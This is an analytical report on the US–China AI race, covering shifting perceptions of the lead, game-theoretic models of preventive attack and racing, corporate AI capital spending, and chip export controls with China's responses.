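Beliefs about the lead can change much faster than any of these measures. Until July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he used the release to argue for a hands-off approach to regulation.

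The evidence that China had erased the US lead was weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a test where people choose which AI-built web page they prefer, but was far behind in the hardest mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the best recent models at cyber tasks, which matter more in a war than web design. The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and added that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

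American policy arguments therefore shifted considerably in response to a change of perhaps two or three months in the real gap. The scare immediately affected racing but not attack, since nobody proposed bombing Moonshot. Attack becomes a serious option only when a government thinks a lead will give its rival lasting power over it.

### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 how a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants. Because war is destructive, two states can usually divide whatever they dispute in a way that both prefer to fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and nobody can force it to honour today's agreement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it may lead the declining state to fight now.

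Suppose a state holds half of whatever is in dispute, which might be influence in Asia. It values war now at 0.35, and it expects to keep 0.3 if its rival gains a decisive AI advantage. If q is the chance of that advantage, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − q) + 0.3q on average. War is the better choice only when

q > (0.5 − 0.35) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.75

If the state expects to keep only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.15 / 0.4, or 0.375. This formula has the same structure as the first-strike threshold but describes a preventive attack instead of a preemptive one.

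Even if a rival's lead stays the same size, a state may come to expect worse treatment from a rival with a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders came to think that an American advantage would threaten their country's survival, they might consider attacking at odds they would otherwise ignore. They would not need proof that such an advantage was technically possible.

The calculation leaves out several things that usually favour peace. It assumes that the state must decide now, although it could wait for better intelligence. It also assumes that the state knows how a war would turn out. An attack might only delay the rival's programme, and war with a nuclear power could be worth far less than 0.35. If war is worth less than what the state would keep under its rival's dominance, attacking is never the better choice.

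This analysis also leaves out bargaining. Suppose the rival's advantage is certain, and the years before it arrives account for a tenth of the stake's total value. The rival could try to buy peace by handing over the entire stake for those years. If the declining state expects to keep 0.3 of the stake afterwards, it gets 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3), or 0.37, which is slightly better than war. If it expects to keep only 0.1, it gets 0.19, which is worse than war. The only concession large enough to prevent war would then be a promise about the future, which the rival can't credibly make.

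### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start one than a country trying to prevent a monopoly. They identified the variables that make preventive war attractive and applied them to three scenarios. Most discussion of preventive war over AI concerns the second case, in which a country that is behind attacks to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, although its abstract refers to preventive "attacks" rather than "war".

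A country with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack than a country that is behind. It would already know what AGI can do, while the country that is behind would have to risk a war over a system that nobody has built. AGI might also improve its weapons and defences enough to reduce the losses it expects from war. Suppose the country with the monopoly holds 0.8 of what is at stake, expects 0.5 if its rival catches up, and values war at 0.7. It would attack if it put the chance of its rival catching up above one in three. China has usually caught up with American models within a year, so the chance would look much higher than that.

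The assumed value of war is the weak point in this example. It could be lower than 0.7 because a lead in AI may not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. If it is 0.55, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Past US behaviour also suggests restraint. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it.

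Some American analysts want Washington to keep open the option of attacking China's AI data centres. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes writes that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. Such an attack would aim to prevent a monopoly, but it would come from the country that is ahead today, whose government may find it especially hard to accept falling behind because it is used to leading.

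The newsletter Import AI infers from the revised paper that experts who tell leaders how much AI may change could make war more likely, because leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to consider attacking. Keeping leaders ignorant is not much safer, since they may learn the same thing suddenly during a crisis. It would be more useful to tell them how uncertain any decisive advantage is and how much a rival could still do to resist it.

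### Models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or war. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

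A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20 before subtracting c.

If c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because it gets 60 by holding back and 50 by accelerating. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should also accelerate, because it gets 30 by accelerating and 10 by holding back. The size of c doesn't affect this second comparison, because c is subtracted from both payoffs. So even an enormous shared danger gives a country no reason to hold back if it is sure that its rival will accelerate.

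The danger does change how much suspicion the two countries can tolerate. In this example, a country should accelerate once it thinks the chance of its rival doing so exceeds 1 − 20/c. That threshold is one in three when c is 30 and nine in ten when c is 200. As in Schelling's burglar story, each side may accelerate when it would rather not, because it expects the other to. However, c has to be the danger as both governments see it. If one of them thinks the risks of AGI are exaggerated, the other's caution will not stop the race.

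Abraham and her colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI. Careful development can then continue if it earns enough along the way. With the numbers above and a c of 10, holding back has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more if the chance is one in two. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close, or when rapid development is profitable in the meantime, as companies hope it will be.

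In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND's Root (2026) models a competition in which countries can harm each other's progress as well as speed up their own. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest version each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and each addition makes the competition worse.

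The two models differ most on the effect of repetition. Repeated rounds can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and her colleagues, because a country that cheats loses its rival's restraint in later rounds, but they add to the instability in Root's model. Neither result is much help in predicting how Washington and Beijing will behave, since the modeller chooses which actions are available. But both models allow cooperation when the shared dangers are large enough, which suggests that a common understanding of those dangers would be more useful than another few months of lead.

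Neither model can show how a changing perception of the lead affects the race. Abraham and her colleagues assume that the countries start level and have the same information. Yet in July 2026 Sacks essentially argued that the United States should choose the accelerated pace because its estimate of China's position had changed.

### An imagined Chinese moonshot

RAND has also studied how people respond to news of a lost lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in RAND's Day After AGI series. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and participants recommended a course of action to the US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and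 asked for government support.

Participants who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, including some that could undermine stability between the two countries. They also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

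Participants all had the same facts about the scenario, so their disagreement came from their beliefs about what AGI would do. They also struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a breakthrough gave its owner a lasting advantage. That ability would help in a real crisis, because a company asking for public money and an intelligence agency that fears missing a breakthrough both have reason to exaggerate.

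Six discussions are too few to show how often real officials would choose the aggressive options, and participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of their choices. The results are better evidence of what officials would argue over. Participants often advocated capital investment and looser energy rules to remove bottlenecks at AI companies, and these measures would speed up the race even if nobody considered an attack.

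### Small, moderate and overwhelming leads

This table combines the calculations for attacking and racing to compare leads of different sizes. The United States leads, and China is deciding whether to attack. The gain from accelerating is based on the RAND payoffs, with a shared danger of 10. The calculation assumes that accelerating alone improves a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points when the lead is small, 15 when it is moderate and 5 when it is overwhelming. All the numbers are illustrative.

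| American lead | China's share now | Share if the lead becomes decisive | Value of war now | Attack threshold | Gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | None: attack never pays | 20: both race |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 12: both race |
| Overwhelming | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | None: attack never pays | 4: restraint is possible |

A small US lead produces the most intense race, because a little extra effort may decide who wins. But crisis stability is high, since China can expect to catch up and so has little reason to attack.

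A moderate American lead weakens both crisis stability and arms-race stability. China has a reason to attack because it can still damage the American programme and has a good deal to lose by waiting. The race also continues because extra effort might still change the result.

An overwhelming lead may calm the country that is behind, which can no longer win a race and would lose badly in a war. It might stop competing for AGI and spend the money on nuclear weapons or hidden data centres instead, so the competition would continue in other areas. But Burdette and Demelash see more danger in an overwhelming lead than in a moderate one, because the leader then has a monopoly to protect. A country also has to pass through a moderate lead to reach an overwhelming one.

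Today's gap of a few months in model quality looks small if progress is gradual. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, even a four-month gap could produce an advantage that the other country cannot overcome, which would put it in the second row. The two governments may also disagree about which row they are in. Washington might see a comfortable lead of a few months in models, while Beijing might conclude from the Colossus 2 data center that the US lead is becoming permanent.

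### Can the leader promise restraint?

The leader could reduce the danger by convincing its rival that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. In the example of the declining state, the threshold for attack doubled when what the state expected to keep rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Convincing the rival is difficult because a government planning to exploit its advantage would make the same promise.

Spending money to show sincerity does not solve this. In a simplified version of the game in *Demonstrating Restraint*, with invented numbers, an honest leader gets 60 if nobody attacks it, a dishonest one gets 100 because it will later exploit its advantage, and either gets nothing if attacked. An honest leader will therefore pay up to 60 to prevent an attack, and a dishonest one up to 100. Since a dishonest leader would match anything an honest one is willing to spend, spending alone does not show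 which kind of leader it is.

A measure works better if it makes the lead harder to exploit. The leader could leave its rival's nuclear deterrent alone, for example by not building the sensor networks needed to find the rival's submarines. It could also put some of its computing power under the control of several countries. A dishonest leader might accept these limits too, but it would then have less power to abuse, so its rival would not need to know its true intentions.

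The leader could also give its rival a larger share of the benefits, which would reduce the incentive to race as well as to attack. In the RAND model, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating from 20 to 10. But the share has to be something the leader can't take back. The leader could cut off online access to a model in an afternoon, but the rival would keep any copy it had downloaded of a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3. Such copies can also help an attacker or a terrorist. Releasing last year's model would be safer than releasing the newest one, but it would reassure the rival less.

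American politics also makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, because a president cannot bind the next one and even a treaty allows withdrawal. Such a promise is easiest to make while the lead is small, when the leader gives up little and its rival has some means of enforcing the bargain. A larger lead makes the promise more important to the rival but less credible.

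## AI capital spending: commercial demand or rivalry

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Most of the evidence suggests that they are responding to customers and domestic competitors, although the spending is growing fast enough to look like an arms race. US–China rivalry affects the spending mainly through government policy.

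### What companies and governments spend

| Company | Spending in 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion (forecast) | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion (forecast) | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion (forecast) | About $45 billion | About +30% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion (forecast) | $34.9 billion | +80% |
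| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion (plan) | Not published | Not published |
| Tencent | About $25 billion (January–September) | $12.1 billion | +527% |
| Alibaba | About $17.5 billion (April–September) | $7.5 billion | +60% |

The American figures come from company statements collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except that Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Tencent's figures come from its third-quarter filing, and Alibaba's from its results, as reported by Rao Fuying (2026) of Tencent News. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is private, and its figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Ding Yu (2026) notes that this figure would be more than double the 2025 total.

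If Tencent repeats its third-quarter spending and Alibaba stays at its recent average, the three Chinese companies will spend at most about $140 billion in 2026. That is roughly a fifth of what the four American companies will spend.

Military spending on AI is much smaller. Bloomberg Government identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020. Even if that has grown tenfold, to $50 billion, it is about 7 per cent of what the four American companies are spending. The 2027 request for Maven and its companion system is about 0.3 per cent of the companies' spending. China publishes no comparable military figure, and its government's largest known contribution is to chip-making. If the PLA also spent $50 billion on AI, that would be about a third of the three Chinese companies' total, so the state's share could be much larger in China.

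### Adding domestic competition to Richardson's equations

In Richardson's arms-race model, customer demand belongs in g and h, the terms for each country's own motives. The coefficients k and l measure each country's reaction to the other. The model has no term for competition between companies in the same country, but one is easy to add.

Suppose a country has two AI companies, and m measures how strongly each reacts to the other's spending. Adding the two companies' equations together changes the country's fatigue term from a to a − m, because domestic competition cancels part of the drag that costs would otherwise impose. If n measures the same thing in the other country, and m and n are smaller than a and b, the race between the countries is stable when

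(a − m)(b − n) > kl

In the earlier stable example, a and b were 1 and k and l were 0.5, so the right side is 0.25. If m and n are 0.6, the left side falls from 1 to 0.16 and the race becomes unstable, even though neither country reacts more strongly to the other. If k and l then fall to 0.2, the right side is 0.04 and the race is stable again. Domestic competition can therefore turn a moderate international reaction into a spiral. If m were larger than a, the companies would drive up each other's spending even without a foreign rival.

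The reaction terms k and l cover companies as well as governments. ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming told his AI staff that the company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030, according to the financial site JRJ (2026). If ByteDance spends more because OpenAI does, China's reaction coefficient rises, even if national security plays no part in the decision.

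### How much customers are paying

Customers already pay for much of the new capacity. Rao reports that Alibaba's revenue from cloud and computing services grew 53 per cent in the third quarter and the division's adjusted profit more than doubled. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35 per cent. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

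But the companies are also spending well ahead of their revenue. The four American companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. It was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Li Jiayi (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, partly because it had paid for computing power in advance. Tencent's new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit over three months by about 15 billion yuan, to 68.1 billion.

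Negative cash flow alone is weak evidence of rivalry, because railways and mobile networks also cost a great deal before they earn much. But some cloud customers depend on the boom in AI investment. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also rent computing power to it, so a slump in AI investment would reduce their cloud revenue too.

Spending also overstates how much capacity the companies are adding. Alibaba attributed its third-quarter increase to rising prices for chip components and the timing of its purchases, as well as customer demand, in an explanation carried by Eastmoney (2026).

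### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic is an example of how customer demand and competition can work together. According to a securities filing of 2 November 2026, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

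Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If Anthropic paid them evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, before salaries and other expenses. Revenue grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring it to $100 billion a year, enough to cover the payments, but Anthropic could not make them if revenue stopped growing.

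Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A company usually pays extra for short-term capacity when demand is higher than it planned for, which supports the commercial explanation. The long-term commitments are a bet on future demand and probably also a way to secure capacity before competitors do.

A Chinese rival isn't needed to explain these figures. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly in January 2025 that the United States should use export controls to stay ahead of China. He may well believe this, but Anthropic would have strong reasons to buy computing power even if he didn't.

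### Investors and governments hear different reasons

Executives tend to give investors commercial reasons for AI spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors that Amazon could afford its spending plan. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet.

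Companies talk more about the foreign rival when they address governments. In May 2025, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave testified at a US Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be whichever country's technology the rest of the world adopted. Describing this commercial goal as a national one gives the government a reason to help.

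Executives have an incentive to tell each audience what it wants to hear. Their statements to investors are probably the better guide to why they spend, because shareholders can sue over misleading ones, while their statements to senators better show which policies they want. A company can also want both to make money and to beat China, and an executive who cares about beating China has little reason to mention it on an earnings call if the investment is expected to make money anyway.

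Chinese commentators are more open about domestic competition. In an August essay on Huxiu (2026), the analyst Pei Pei wrote that only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were still investing in every part of the AI industry, from chips to apps, and that whichever stopped first would fall behind. Baidu and Kuaishou, two other large internet companies, were each spending only 6–8 billion yuan a quarter. This is one analyst's opinion, but it describes m in the extended equations almost exactly.

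### What changed after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 offers a natural test of whether commercial demand or rivalry drives AI capital spending, because it seemed to show that a company could build an excellent model cheaply. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

The American companies did not cut their spending plans after DeepSeek released R1. Microsoft had already announced that it would spend $80 billion on data centres in its fiscal year. Meta announced $60–65 billion four days after the release, and in early February Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. They had probably made most of these plans before anyone understood what DeepSeek had done.

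Continued spending after the DeepSeek episode doesn't show whether commercial demand or rivalry drove the boom, because either would lead companies to keep spending. If AI becomes cheaper, customers may use so much more of it that companies need more chips. A company worried about DeepSeek as a competitor would invest more, and so would a company that wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. The episode does count against the idea that companies were spending only because they thought good models had to be expensive.

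The response in China is more informative. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. The success of DeepSeek, which like Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, showed that a small domestic company could overtake it. Pei points out that DeepSeek's low-cost approach didn't last long, because when the company later raised money, it too began by building a large data centre.

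By contrast, Tencent's capital spending fell 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the company's lower budget for 2025 to the availability of AI chips and says its strategy had not changed, so the fall does not show that Tencent was losing interest in AI. The 527 per cent rise a year later is therefore partly a recovery, though it still took spending to nearly five times its level in the third quarter of 2024.

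Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington in July 2026, but by October the American companies' combined forecast for 2026 capital spending had slipped from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. If their budgets reacted strongly to Chinese progress, the forecast should have risen. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

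This does not rule out a reaction, because companies can't buy many more chips at three months' notice. Several expect to spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars. But they had been raising their forecasts since January, long before K3. I think the two episodes suggest that k, the American reaction to China, is low for company budgets, though they are too few to estimate its value.

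### How policy brings the rival country back in

Government policy can make AI capital spending depend on rivalry with another country even when customers provide all the money. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and on the same day the president ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres. If a company then gets a permit and builds sooner, the government's concern about China has sped up a data centre meant to serve the company's customers.

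In an invented example, Washington clears enough obstacles for American companies to build $4 billion more for every extra $10 billion China spends. Beijing offers enough support to bring out $2 billion more for every extra $10 billion the Americans spend. An extra $10 billion in China therefore leads to $4 billion in the United States, which leads to another $0.8 billion in China, so the reaction soon dies away. With strong domestic competition (m and n at 0.6), each country's response is two and a half times as large because companies also react to their domestic competitors. The same $10 billion then leads to $10 billion in the United States and another $5 billion in China. The race is still stable, but Chinese spending eventually rises by twice the original increase.

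Not every subsidy is a sign of rivalry. The American tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which helps companies buying tractors as well as those building data centres. To attribute a subsidy to k, we need some evidence that the government would not have offered it without the rival.

Rivalry can also change what companies buy. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance is devoting a larger share of its budget to Chinese chips, partly to limit geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing has asked companies to. A purely commercial buyer would also care about geopolitical risk, but probably not about Beijing's request.

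Rivalry can also reduce spending. In November 2026, Wu said that new export controls on computing power could lead Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. He expected its cloud revenue to grow by 30–45 per cent in 2027, slower than in the latest quarter. Low Chinese spending may therefore partly reflect American policy and be a poor guide to what Chinese companies want. Richardson's equations have no term for one country making it harder for the other to build.

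### The dispute over the term "arms race"

The best-known argument against calling AI competition an arms race is *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, which Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2021. Scharre wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that its largest benefits to a country may come from higher productivity.

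He then applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires the military spending of two or more rival countries to grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry and not because of domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, such as having roughly comparable capabilities. But the $5 billion the Pentagon spent on AI in 2020 was only about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

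Scharre's conclusion about military spending still holds. The Pentagon would have had to add about $35 billion in a single year to raise the growth of its $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent. Even a tenfold rise in its AI spending since 2020 would have added only about $7.5 billion a year.

The four American companies' spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2024, far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race. Scharre anticipated the objection that private spending should count. Private investment was already larger than military investment in 2021, but he argued that including it would make the term "arms race" less accurate, because most of it did not go into weapons.

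That reply is weaker in 2026 because American forces now run Maven on a commercial cloud, although most of the money still pays for civilian services. A Chinese planner who counts only the Pentagon's AI budget would miss most of the computing power that American forces could use in a war. It is harder to show that the spending meets Wallace's condition about motives for an "arms race", because customers and domestic competitors seem to explain most of the growth.

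Some of the dispute is about what "arms race" means. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper run by the official People's Daily, used the phrase in a headline about internet companies' spending on AI computing. It was describing competition between companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, not the kind of arms race that Beijing officially opposes. The phrase can have either meaning in both Chinese and English, so a foreign analyst who counts how often it appears could easily misread the headline as a statement about the United States.

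Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he warned that it could be dangerous even if spending stayed low, because militaries that believe they are in a race may cut short their testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The mistake happened without a foreign rival, but believing that China was about to field a better system would add to the same pressure.

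Arms-race stability depends less on whether the boom meets Wallace's definition than on whether each country's spending makes the other spend more. On the evidence so far, American companies would be spending heavily even if China had no AI industry. Chinese companies probably react more strongly to American companies than the reverse, because they are trying to catch up.

### What a fall in demand would reveal

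The drivers are hard to separate while all of them push spending upwards. A slump would make it easier.

| Event | If customers drive spending | If domestic competitors drive it | If the rival country drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand falls | Companies cut soon afterwards | Companies wait until one cuts, then the others follow | Governments pay to keep capacity growing |
| A domestic competitor cuts back | The others may expand to take its customers | The others cut too | Little changes |
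| The other country's companies cut back | Little changes | Little changes | Spending falls |

Pei thought in August that growth in AI revenue had slowed since July, and that the big Chinese companies might review their plans if that growth reversed. A slump had not begun by the third quarter. Alibaba's capital spending fell by about 25% from the second quarter, but Tencent's rose by more than 50% and Alibaba's cloud revenue growth accelerated.

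If customers lost interest in AI, spending could still stay high for a while because companies have already committed to so many future purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of these commitments at the end of September. In the first months of a fall in demand, an observer might therefore mistake spending under old contracts for determination to beat China.

Companies in trouble would also have a strong reason to tell governments that China was about to win. If Washington lent them money, it might be protecting banks, jobs and pension funds as much as its position in AI. The loan's conditions would be better evidence of the government's motives than the loan itself. A government worried mainly about the economy would let companies cancel data centres that nobody needed, while one worried mainly about China would pay them to keep building, or reserve the spare capacity for its own laboratories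 and armed forces.

A slump in only one country could make the other look stronger than it was. If American companies cut back while Beijing kept supporting Chinese ones, officials in Washington might see their lead shrinking and begin to subsidise spending that had been commercial. Existing data centres would also remain, and Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so a government could rent or buy idle computing power cheaply long after the boom ended.

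## Chip export controls and China's response

American and Chinese companies may invest mostly for their own reasons, but their governments react to each other over chips. Since October 2022, the US has limited the AI chips that China can buy. China has responded with subsidies, limits on mineral exports and, in October 2026, draft controls on its own AI technology.

### What Washington restricted

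The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. According to the bureau, limits on Americans' work in Chinese chip factories followed on 12 October, five days after the first restrictions.

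The official reason for the 2022 chip export controls was military. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes the bureau's aim of keeping China from buying or making "certain high-end chips used in military applications". But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had given a broader reason, that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

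Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, designed slower chips for China that stayed just inside the limits, and the US government tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July.

In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to export a much more powerful chip, the H200, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Sales to China could not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chips sold in the United States. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such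 imports at the same time. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Ten months later Washington tightened the rules again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in other countries. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one towards this limit, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most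 buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because Washington fears that chips sent there will end up in China.

Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include the H200 policy. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors that same week that it had stopped sending the licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

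| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei (May) | Opens a second state chip fund (October) |
| 2022 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment (October) | Complains to the World Trade Organization (December) |
| 2023 | Tightens the limits on chips (October) | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium (August) and more graphite products (December) |
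| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory and blacklists 140 more companies | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Extends its rare-earth controls ten days later |
| November 2025 | Suspends the extension for a year | Suspends its own extension for a year |
| January 2026 | Allows some H200 sales | Holds most of the chips back at the border |
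| October–November 2026 | Restricts chip rental abroad | Proposes controls on 23 AI technologies |

### Subsidies, domestic chips and minerals

China's main state fund for chipmakers, often called the Big Fund, began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 raised 344 billion, or about $47 billion. The third round is still smaller than Alibaba's three-year plan for cloud and AI infrastructure. The first round came eight years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot be the original reason for the policy. The second followed American restrictions on Huawei. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) describes those restrictions as the moment many Chinese technology companies first understood how suddenly they could lose a supplier.

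Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 officials discouraged purchases of the H20, and in November Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing did not welcome H200 sales when Washington allowed them. In January White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The next month Beijing let in a few H200s under individual import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences were understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

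By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips could do the work of about seven data centres like Huawei's in Horinger. China is short of computing power, so by delaying approval Beijing is considering more than this year's AI models. The delay may partly be a bargaining tactic, or a way to guarantee Huawei customers.

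China's quickest reactions have been its mineral controls. The mineral export ban of December 2024 is the clearer response to chip controls, because it came one day after the United States announced new ones. A year later China's commerce ministry (2025) suspended part of the ban until 27 November 2026 under a trade truce. In April 2025 China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and many machines. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. The licence requirement came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chips were not the immediate cause.

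Retaliation of this kind does not require either side to build anything, so it is not an arms race until the targeted country invests in its own supply. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, much as the Chinese government invests in chipmakers.

### Controls on China's own AI

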